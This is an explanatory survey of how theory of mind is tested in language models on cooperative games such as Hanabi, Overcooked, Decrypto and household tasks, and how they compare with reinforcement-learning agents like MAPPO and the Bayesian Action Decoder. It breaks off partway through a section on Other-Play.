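# Theory of mind in language models on cooperative tasks, compared with trained reinforcement-learning agents

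## What are theory of mind, cooperative tasks and trained baselines?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to predict or choose actions. Psychologists have studied it for decades in apes and children. Artificial intelligence researchers now look for it in language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, using games and simulated missions where a team succeeds only if its members work out what the others know and intend. For some of these tasks, the baselines are capable agents that had already been trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which means by trial and reward on the task itself, usually over millions of steps. A language-model agent receives the task as text and normally has no training on it, but it can play the same game under the same scoring.

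The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 paper *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, which defines it as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. In practice, this covers two abilities, and an individual can have one without the other: correctly reporting what somebody believes (literal theory of mind) and acting in a way that suits what they believe (functional theory of mind).

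### Beliefs about beliefs

In the classic test of theory of mind, the test-taker must recognize that a character in a story holds a belief the test-taker knows is false. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story in which Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. The test-taker must say where Murat will look when he comes back. The correct answer is the drawer, because he still believes the chocolate is there. A child who gives that answer has formed a first-order belief, which here is a belief about what Murat believes. Most three-year-olds wrongly name the toy box, where the chocolate really is. Children start to pass at around four.

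In a harder version of the test, Murat walks past the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but Ayla does not notice him. The child is asked, "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look?" The right answer is the drawer, because Ayla wrongly thinks Murat still believes the chocolate is there. To work that out, the child needs a second-order belief, which is a belief about what Ayla believes about Murat's belief. Children pass this version one to three years later than the simpler one. Between two partners in a game, a second-order belief is what I think you believe about my beliefs.

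A child who answers "toy box" here might mean the chocolate's real location or the place where Murat will actually look, and the experimenter cannot tell which. Arslan and colleagues therefore used a variant in which the mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand while both children are away. "TV stand" is then a zero-order answer, which takes nobody's perspective, "toy box" is a first-order answer and "drawer" is a second-order one. They tested 72 children aged five and six, and only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% were zero-order, so most of the children who failed were reasoning about a mind, but one level short of what the question required.

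### Fully cooperative tasks

A task is fully cooperative when all agents share one reward, so that nobody gains by misleading a partner. The tasks of most interest for theory of mind add a second condition, that each agent sees only part of the state. The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out its parts, which in words are these:

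- a set of agents, and for each agent a set of actions
- a set of states, where a state is the full truth about the world at one moment, and a distribution over starting states
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once everybody has acted
- a single reward function for the whole team
- for each agent a set of observations, with the probability of each observation given the new state and the actions
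- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of later rewards

Each agent chooses its actions using only its own history of observations and actions. Its policy is the rule that maps these histories to actions, and the joint policy π consists of all the agents' policies. The team's score is the expected return, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], which is the discounted sum of rewards averaged over the chance events in the game.

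Partial views make such problems grow very quickly. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories over three steps. Each agent then has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 128² = 16,384 joint policies. A fourth step raises the pair's total to more than a billion. Amato describes the worst-case complexity of an exact solution as essentially doubly exponential, and in practice researchers train agents to find good policies rather than search for the best one.

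The problem is much simpler if every agent sees the whole state, because each can compute the best joint plan and carry out its own part. However, several joint plans may be equally good, and an agent cannot see which one its partner is following. Of the two games that researchers use most for these comparisons, Overcooked shows agents the whole state, while Hanabi hides each player's own cards from them.

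### Hanabi and its two scoring rules

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), arguing that it brings reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions to the foreground. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on a stack, for a maximum of 25.

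On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight information tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card does not fit on a stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn.

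Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need. So good teams have to communicate more with a hint than its literal content.

Published scores follow two rules for when a team loses its third life. Under the game's printed rule, the score becomes zero. Bard and colleagues use this rule, as do Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Under the other rule, the team keeps the points it had. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) score their language-model teams this way in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) calls the two schemes "strict" and "lenient".

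The choice of scoring rule matters little unless a team often loses all its lives, as partners who misread each other can. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with each of two bots. The first bot had trained only with copies of itself, and the second with a method meant to suit unfamiliar partners. Under lenient scoring, games with the first bot averaged 9.15 and games with the second averaged 15.75. But teams lost their third life in 85% of games with the first bot and 45% with the second. If those games had counted as zero, the averages would have been at most 3.75 and 13.75, since the maximum score is 25. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which rule each paper used.

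### One red hint at three depths

On the first turn of a two-player game, Ana hints "red" to Ben and points to one card. Ben sees no red card anywhere else.

The hint literally means only that the card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, and only a 1 can start the red stack, so the card is playable with probability 3/10. Because a wrong play loses a life, a player who reasons no further will keep the card.

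Ben can also ask why Ana used a token on this card, which she can see and he cannot. Suppose she would give the hint with probability p if the card were playable and with probability q if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is playable becomes 0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7q). If Ana hints at random, p equals q and the chance stays at 3/10. If she is ten times as likely to give the hint for a playable card, the chance rises to about 0.81. If she would never give it for an unplayable card, the chance is 1. So Ben plays the card because of a first-order attribution about what Ana knows and what she wants him to do. Bard and colleagues observe that human beginners do this in their first game.

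Ana had to foresee that inference. She knows that the card is the red 1, but Ben does not. She could have hinted "1", which at the start of the game guarantees that any one of the cards it identifies is playable. But if Ben also holds two yellow 1s, he may try to play both and lose a life on the second, so she might prefer to hint "red". That hint makes sense only if she expects Ben to conclude that she means "play this". Her expectation is a second-order belief because it is about Ben's belief about her intention.

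Ben's conclusion is reasonable, but the hint doesn't force it. Players also hint to stop a partner from throwing away the last copy of a card, and a team could just as well agree that a lone colour hint means "keep this one". A shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content is a convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which the fact that a hinted card is green is grounded information, while "green, so playable" holds only among players who follow the same convention. Once a convention is in place, neither player needs to think about the other. An agent that has learned "single colour hint, so play" over millions of games makes the same move as Ben, which is why a good Hanabi score is hard to read as evidence of theory of mind.

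### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. At every timestep, each cook moves in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while it cooks, then put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. A standard game lasts 400 timesteps.

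The environment has five standard layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the work. In Coordination Ring, they have to move between two corners without blocking each other, and in Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter works better than carrying them around it.

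Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes the game as fully observable. The game therefore does not meet the second condition of a Dec-POMDP task. An agent has no secret facts to share, but it cannot see its partner's plan. Carroll and colleagues describe a human who stands near the dishes and a finished soup while the agent faces a pot with room for another onion. The quickest division of labour is for the human to add the onion and the agent to serve the soup. If the human is about to pick up a plate instead, an agent that assumes perfect play will still go to get a dish. Reading the partner's intentions helps here, but an agent can also earn many points by being fast and staying out of the way.

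### How each kind of agent gets its policy

The policy of a modern RL agent is usually a neural network that turns an observation, coded as numbers, into a choice of action. Its choices are close to random at first. In self-play, one learning process controls every seat. The copies play a game, the team collects its reward, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that choices that led to high returns become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Bard and colleagues proposed a budget of 100 million turns for research on efficient learning in Hanabi, and they trained one of their own agents for 20 billion steps. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π¹, π²), where the superscripts stand for the seats, and this objective doesn't include play with any other partner.

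A language-model agent combines a pretrained model with a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory and helper code around it. In the usual loop, as Amato describes it, a hand-written function converts the state into text, a prompt adds the rules and legal actions, the model picks an action, and more code translates that choice into moves in the game. For example, the agents in *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) keep the rules, the current situation and past actions in separate memories. In Overcooked, their code turns a choice such as picking up an onion into individual steps across the kitchen. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these text agents from code agents, where the model reads the game description once and writes a program that plays for every player.

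The scaffold in each study is worth checking because it may do part of the task for the model. In Ramesh and colleagues' most basic Hanabi prompt, the model sees the tokens, the discards, the partners' cards, a list of legal moves and what each partner already knows from earlier hints. The models gave redundant hints without that last item. So even this sparse prompt provides some of the information about other players' knowledge that a test of theory of mind might be expected to make the model track itself. Trained agents get similar help, since the standard Hanabi software includes past hint information in every observation by default. Amato points out that language-model agents also receive the rules in plain language and hand-built scaffolding, which the RL baselines do not. The RL baselines, however, have practised the game for longer than any human could.

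### Self-play and cross-play scores

A self-play score measures how well an agent does with copies of itself. Cross-play pairs agents that were trained or built separately. For two agents i and j, Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score as the average return over both role assignments:

J(i, j) = ½ E[ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²) ]

Here πᵢ¹ is the policy of agent i in the first role. The average matters because roles can differ, as they do for the two cooks in Asymmetric Advantages, and a pair may perform well in one role assignment and badly when they swap.

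A game from the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues shows how much the two scores can differ. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they earn a point only if they pick the same one. An agent that trains with itself soon settles on one lever, say the third, and scores 1. An agent from another training run settles on the seventh and also scores 1. When these two agents play together, they always score 0. The levers are equally good, so each run settled on one arbitrarily, and nothing made the two runs settle on the same one.

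In Hanabi, the ties are between possible meanings of a hint. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one method, varying only the random seed and network size. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner from their own training run, but only 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

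Self-play does not have this problem in games like chess and Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to show that an unexpected move by an opponent can only help an agent, while one by a partner can hurt it. In the competitive example, an agent that plans for the opponent's best reply expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative example, an agent that counts on its partner's best reply expects 8 points but gets 1 if the partner does something else.

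Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating with an independently developed partner without earlier contact or agreement on the task. Hu and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2020, let the developers agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on anything specific to the game. Ad-hoc teamwork is broader. The partner may be built by any method or be a human, and some versions allow a few games to get acquainted.

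These terms come from reinforcement learning and fit language models a little loosely. Hayler and colleagues count two instances of the same model with the same prompt as self-play. But those instances have never trained on the game together, so any convention they share has to come from the model's general training and the wording of the prompt. Some of the models they tested failed to coordinate even with copies of themselves.

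## How can a cooperative task test a language model for theory of mind?

The first widely discussed tests of theory of mind in language models used written stories, with no partner or game. In 2023, Michal Kosinski gave models false-belief stories of the kind psychologists use with children. In one, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% when completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. Kosinski concluded that the best models did as well on such stories as nine-year-old children. In his view, one could either accept that the models have theory of mind or doubt the tests.

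Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the stories so that the right answer changed. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a probability of 99% to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself. Ullman compares this to a machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

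A model can also answer an altered story wrongly for other reasons. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps and found that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. A model that doesn't make this inference might still reason correctly about beliefs once it is given that fact.

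Later models did better on the original stories. GPT-4 matched humans on false-belief tasks in a 2024 collection of tests, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. New stories avoid this problem only for a while, because developers can train models on those too. In a cooperative game, the partner's moves keep creating situations that nobody has written down before. The model also has to act on whatever it infers about its partner.

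### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, found that a language model can predict what a partner will do without using the prediction. They therefore measure prediction and action separately. Psychologists usually assume that a person who can make such a prediction will use it.

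Their measure of literal theory of mind is the distance between what the partner does and what the model predicts. In the simplest case, this is the percentage of wrong predictions, but the definition also covers predictions of beliefs, intentions or emotions. Their measure of functional theory of mind is regret, which is the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response to this particular partner:

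Regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward that the best response would have earned.

Their first experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 per round. A player who chooses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round. The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's moves and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the best response to its prediction.

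| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMax learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. The RMax learner is a small RL program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked. It starts without knowing the payoffs and trains only during the 100 rounds, so this experiment includes a trained agent, although a very simple one.

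Riemer and colleagues then gave a newer model, Llama-3 70B, the opponent's actual next move. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, and 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising reward. This remaining regret did not come from failing to predict the opponent. Prompt length seems to have contributed, since removing the record of earlier rounds from the same prompt cut regret in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.767 to 0.206. A functional score therefore reflects any difficulty in turning a belief into a move, including some difficulties that have nothing to do with other minds.

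By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, played slightly better than the RMax learner but predicted the opponent correctly only 64% of the time. However, it did worse than the RMax learner against an opponent with a tit-for-tat style of play, with a regret of 0.906 compared with 0.224. In the Battle of the Sexes, a cooperative game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match, the DeepSeek model had less regret than the RMax learner with both kinds of partner.

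### Does theory of mind require a model of the partner?

An agent could do well on the functional measure without representing its partner's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this, arguing that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, separately from the method. A prediction can be perfect even if it depends on something that merely correlates with what the partner is considering. RL methods can also represent the same behaviours whether or not they build a model of their surroundings. If every behaviour is possible without a partner model, they see no reason to include one in the definition.

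Ullman disagrees, arguing that people judge intelligence partly by the process behind the behaviour. It is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a motion detector that plays a recording of the same words. On this view, a false-belief test can be valid for children and still be weak evidence about a machine, because there are independent reasons to think the machine works differently. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman, distinguishes between matching people's behaviour and matching the computation that produces it, and recommends more work on the second.

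Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, also requires a machine with theory of mind to do more than predict others' actions. It must be able to explain those actions, and should simulate others with its own reasoning when it has no evidence about them. One expected benefit is better prediction in rare situations. Cuzzolin does not say how an agent that learned its theories from ordinary observations would get that benefit.

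The two sides disagree less about behaviour than they seem to. With a fixed set of partners, an agent that has memorised a response for each one can score as well as an agent that reasons about them. The difference should appear when both agents face a new partner or situation. Riemer and colleagues' argument about RL methods shows that a good policy without a partner model exists, but not that training will find one or that the policy will still work when the partner changes. Tests with unfamiliar partners are therefore informative even for someone who cares mainly about the mechanism. They matter most for trained agents, whose scores may depend on a convention that only their training partners share.

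### Four test designs

Researchers have used four main designs to look for theory of mind in cooperative tasks.

| Design | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Belief questions during play | The model can report what a partner knows in a new situation | Whether the answer affects the model's moves |
| A task that requires the partner's belief | The team took account of what its members knew | Why a team failed, and whether a successful team reasoned or followed a convention |
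| Multiple-choice questions on frozen game states | The model gets one step right, in positions that are the same for every model | Whether it can get through a whole game, where its own mistakes change what comes next |
| Removal of a belief-reasoning step | The step contributes to the score with this scaffold | Whether the content about beliefs helped or just the extra reasoning |

The second design depends on the task requiring knowledge of the partner. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking this by taking the best response to one partner, using it with another partner drawn at random, and measuring the average loss per step. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents who always play the same move, the loss is 1.0, because the old response wins, ties and loses equally often. If the loss is close to zero, one routine suits every partner, and even a perfect score is little evidence of adaptation.

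### Belief reports and scores in Hanabi

In the 2023 bomb-defusal comparison, models answered questions about beliefs during a mission. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly tests models during five-player games of Hanabi. Whenever a player gives a hint, it also writes down its reason and how it expects the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient writes down its own interpretation, and another language model compares these statements. The first-order score is high if the recipient's interpretation matches the reason for the hint, and the second-order score is high if the hinter predicted that interpretation correctly.

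Liang and colleagues tested 14 models, each in 30 to 50 games of Hanabi. All the models scored higher on first-order than on second-order theory of mind. DeepSeek-R1 played best, averaging 30.0 on a 100-point scale, or about 7.5 of Hanabi's 25 points, followed by GPT-4.1 with 28.6. First-order scores correlated with game scores at 0.76, and second-order scores at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's hint matters more for cooperation than predicting how a partner will interpret one.

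That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The correlation of 0.76 can be reproduced from the 14 model averages, but with so few points the standard 95% intervals run from about 0.38 to 0.92 for first-order scores and from 0.07 to 0.85 for second-order scores. General ability could also raise both the belief scores and the game scores. Good belief reports did not guarantee good play. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B had almost the same first-order score, 81.7 and 82.3, and the Llama model had the better second-order score, but it averaged 7.2 in the game while the Qwen model averaged 22.9. Liang and colleagues did not include a trained Hanabi agent, although strong ones existed.

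### Tasks that depend on what a partner knows

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, most of them for two or three agents, set in a simulated 3D house. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. In one task, an agent knows which kitchen cabinet a picture frame belongs on but can't enter the kitchen. In one failed run, this agent spent 15 turns on its own parts of the task without telling the others which cabinet to use. Meanwhile, a partner guessed the wrong cabinet and had the frame put there. By the time the agent sent the right cabinet number, that partner had no messages left.

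The researchers use several checks to make failures like this one informative. A planning program confirms that each task has a solution. The researchers also reject any task that test agents can't complete when given all the private information, which removes tasks that are too hard for other reasons, such as navigation. The tasks vary in how deeply knowledge is nested. At the deepest level, one agent must know that a second agent knows that a third knows some fact.

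The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini models. A run counts as a functional success if the objects end up in the right state. At the end, the researchers also ask each agent what another agent knows, and the answers give the literal score. On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, while the models answered 45% of these questions correctly.

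Comparing averages is fairer, because one of those two numbers requires three successes in a row and the other is an average over single runs. A large gap remains on the hard tasks, where the seven models completed about 5% of runs and answered 45% of belief questions correctly. Gemini-Pro, the strongest at answering questions, got 63.3% right but completed 6.7% of its runs. On the standard tasks, both averages were about 19%, and Gemini-Pro scored higher there on completing runs (39.2%) than on answering questions (27.5%), as did Gemini-Flash.

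The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks probably explains part of this difference. Their task-writing program learned from examples, and for the hard set 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete. This directly lowers the functional score but not the score on the belief questions. Still, the failures seem to involve partners' knowledge. The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to problems such as withheld information, wasted messages and requests that a partner could not carry out. They did not test any trained agents.

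In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller task with no house and no messages. It relies on Schelling points, choices people converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. Two copies of a model each receive a profession, say tailor and surgeon, and both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". They win if they pick the same word.

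The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it fits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the tailor should pick "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. The surgeon should expect this and pick "scalpel" too.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and pick "bicycle", the word unrelated to either.

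In all three conditions, each player also knows how much the other knows. The words stay the same across conditions, so a fixed habit, such as always picking the word that fits both professions, can't work in all of them. Two players who choose at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16.

Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all games in the first two conditions. When one player lacked information, most models chose it in only 20% to 30% of games, usually because the informed player did not account for what the other player didn't know. When neither player had information, almost every model failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble, unless the prompt told the model to consider what the other player knew.

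The researchers had a model check the players' written reasoning instead of giving a separate belief quiz. In many failed games, the reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the players still chose different words. Riemer and colleagues found the same gap between reporting and acting. The evidence is limited because there are only ten sets of professions and no humans played the game for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists and judged the reasoning, so the lists may suit its own associations unusually well. None of the players was an RL agent trained on the game.

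### Cooperation with an eavesdropper

Players have more need to consider a partner's beliefs when the team must also keep a secret. In the board game Decrypto, two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three digits, each referring to a keyword, and gives one hint per digit. Bob tries to guess the code, and so does an opponent, Eve, who has seen all the earlier hints and codes but not the keywords. Alice's hints must be clear enough for Bob to understand without being so obvious that they help Eve. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they last eight turns.

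Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, added belief questions to this game. After Alice had chosen her hints, they asked her to predict Eve's guess. Most models predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would get the code right, but she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess among 24 codes. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. Their predictions were both inaccurate and inconsistent with their choice of hints, since Alice should have given different hints if she expected Eve to succeed.

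The exception was Llama 3.1-70B, an older model that recognised Eve's ignorance on the first turn. Despite its better belief reports, it cooperated much less well with humans than Claude 3.7 with extended thinking did. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between human pairs and an AI Eve, then replaced the human Bob with different models. The humans had won 40% of the games. Claude 3.7 would have won 17%, and Llama 3.1-70B only 3%. A smaller Llama model with additional training on theory-of-mind stories did slightly worse than the same model without it.

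Decrypto also shows how well a team can do without reasoning about beliefs. Lupu and colleagues wrote simple programs that choose and decode hints using a table of word similarities. Two programs with the same table play extremely well together and beat the language models. Two with different tables coordinate well only when the hints stay close to the keywords. With more distant hints, most of their games end in misunderstandings. When the programs had to decode the recorded human hints, they lost all ten games. The programs follow hand-written rules based on word data, and the study includes no agent trained on Decrypto by reinforcement learning.

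These results are from early 2025 models. *The Decrypto Benchmark* still reports in its 2026 conference abstract that reasoning models did worse on the belief questions than older models, and compares the gaps to those of children under five. Newer models are much better at keeping track of who knows what.

### Giving a model the correct beliefs

A model that fails a cooperative task may have misjudged what others believe or failed to use a correct judgement. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, separate these causes by putting the correct beliefs into the prompt. If performance then rises, the model had trouble working out the beliefs, but if it stays low, the trouble was in turning them into actions.

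They used this method with six models on household tasks and calendar scheduling. In the scheduling task, a model reads the whole story but has to propose the best plan for each of five people using only what that person knows. In their small example, three people, A, B and C, are all free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. Then B becomes busy at 14:00 and C at 15:00, and each tells only A. If everybody wants the earliest possible time, A should propose 16:00, B should propose 15:00 and C should still propose 14:00. C's proposal is correct given what C knows, even though B is busy at that time.

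Claude Opus 5.5 worked out all 455 sets of beliefs in the comparison correctly but produced the best plan in only 309 cases (68%). On a smaller set of 335 cases, including the correct beliefs in the prompt raised the number of best plans from 232 to 259, and to 283 when the beliefs were in symbolic form. Since the model already had the beliefs right, even this gain may come from the clearer layout. Many of the remaining failures were plans that respected everybody's calendar but moved more appointments than necessary, which is a weakness in optimisation and gives little evidence about theory of mind. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found the best plan every time.

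The scheduling scores are also limited because, in 466 of 485 cases, the best plan given everything in the story is also the best plan given what the person knows. A model can therefore ignore the person's perspective and still do well. The two plans differ in only 19 cases. Gemini got all 19 right, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each. This is a very small sample, but it is more relevant to theory of mind than the overall planning scores.

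The same models produced different results on the household tasks. Claude reported 71% of beliefs correctly but completed 38 of 40 tasks, so it acted better than it reported. When the prompt correctly stated what its partners believed, it completed 37. The same information raised the smaller Qwen3.5-27B's total from 22 to 30. In these tasks, the strongest models of October 2026 had little left to gain from being told their partners' beliefs.

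Yin and colleagues also paused the household tasks at 218 points and asked where a certain person should go to fetch an object. Agashe and colleagues' CoordinationQA also uses paused game states, with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt correctly stated people's beliefs, the small Qwen3.5-4B answered all 218 questions correctly but succeeded in only 8 of 40 full tasks. Choosing a sensible next step is much easier than deciding which goals to pursue and whom to ask over a whole episode. Without the help, the model answered 145 questions correctly, but each time it had made at least one mistake about somebody's beliefs. This is possible because a correct choice may depend on only one of the beliefs in the situation.

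For comparison, the researchers wrote three fixed programs for the household tasks. One relied on what each person believed and completed 42 of 43 tasks. Another used the true locations regardless of what people knew and completed 13. The third mostly explored and completed 39, so a team could do well by searching the house instead of keeping track of beliefs. These programs were the only agents in the study that weren't language models, and none had learned by reinforcement learning.

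### Removing the belief step

The last design takes a scaffold that makes the model reason about its partner before each move, and runs the task again without that step. A lower score shows that the step was useful, but removing it also removes some general reasoning. In Riemer and colleagues' tests of Mixtral in rock-paper-scissors, regret per round was 0.881 with a plain question-and-answer prompt, 0.676 when the model first had to predict the opponent's move, and 0.648 when the prompt just asked for step-by-step reasoning. A researcher who compared only the first two prompts might credit the improvement to theory of mind, when ordinary reasoning helped at least as much. The better comparison replaces the step about the partner with a similar amount of reasoning about something else in the game.

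## How do reinforcement-learning agents learn to cooperate, and do they model their partners?

An RL agent may score well because it reasons about its partner, because it learned a convention in training, or because its routine works with almost any partner. Training methods differ in which of these they encourage, so a baseline's training method matters.

### MAPPO and the shared critic

One common baseline is MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation. It trains two neural networks. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward the team can still expect. After each batch of games, the algorithm works out the advantage of every move, which in its simplest form is

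Aₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ)

Here Rₜ is the reward the team went on to collect, and V(sₜ) is the critic's earlier estimate of that reward. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose that move in similar situations. It also limits how far one update can change the actor, so a few lucky games don't overturn the policy.

In a team game, it is hard to tell whose move earned the reward. MAPPO makes this easier by giving the critic more information than any one player has. If Ana hints "red" to Ben in Hanabi, a critic given both hands can account for whether Ben's card is playable. The actor still gets only its own player's view, and the critic is used only during training. In a simpler variant, independent PPO (IPPO), the critic has the same limited view as the actor.

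Neither method includes a component that represents the partner's beliefs. An actor network with memory could learn to track what a partner knows if doing so raised the score. But self-play doesn't require this tracking, because the partner always follows the same policy as the agent.

### Decoding a partner's signals

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) built the missing inference into an agent by hand in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, which they tested on Hanabi, all players track a public belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden cards based only on what everybody can see.

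The method works as if the team had a coach who sees only public information. Before each move, the coach announces what the acting player should do for every set of cards that player might be looking at. The player then looks at the actual cards and follows the instruction. Since everyone heard the announcement, everyone can rule out the cards that would have led to a different move:

P(f | u) ∝ P(f) if π̂(f) = u, and 0 otherwise

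Here f is what the acting player privately sees, u is the move, and π̂ is the coach's instruction. Suppose the coach told Ana to "hint red if Ben's red card is playable, otherwise discard". Once she hints red, Ben's red card can only be one of the playable cards. In practice there is no coach, and each player computes the same instruction using the same program and a shared random seed.

The agents averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi, about nine points more than the best earlier learning agents. Their uncertainty about the hidden hands was 40% lower than if they had used only the literal content of hints. Foerster and colleagues describe the belief update as closely related to the theory-of-mind reasoning people do when they ask why someone chose one action over another.

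However, the update is much easier than the reasoning people do. The agent has its partner's exact policy, so it doesn't have to work out how the partner chooses moves. The public belief is the same for everyone, so the agent doesn't need beliefs about beliefs either. Both advantages disappear when the partner runs a different program.

The Simplified Action Decoder, which Hengyuan Hu and Foerster introduced in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), leaves out the explicit belief calculation. Agents have to try random moves during training, and a partner who sees a random hint learns little about what a deliberate one means. The method therefore shows the partner both the move the agent made and the move it would have made without the randomness, so the network can learn for itself what each move conveys. After training, the random moves stop and the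 two moves are the same.

The twelve Hanabi agents that did badly with partners from other training runs used this method. Each had become very good at decoding signals, but only those that followed the conventions of its own training run.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-Play changes self-play so that such private codes stop working. Hu and colleagues start from the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. The colours in Hanabi are an example, because swapping red and blue everywhere leaves the game the same. The usual self-play objective J(π¹, π²) becomes

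J_OP(π) = E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

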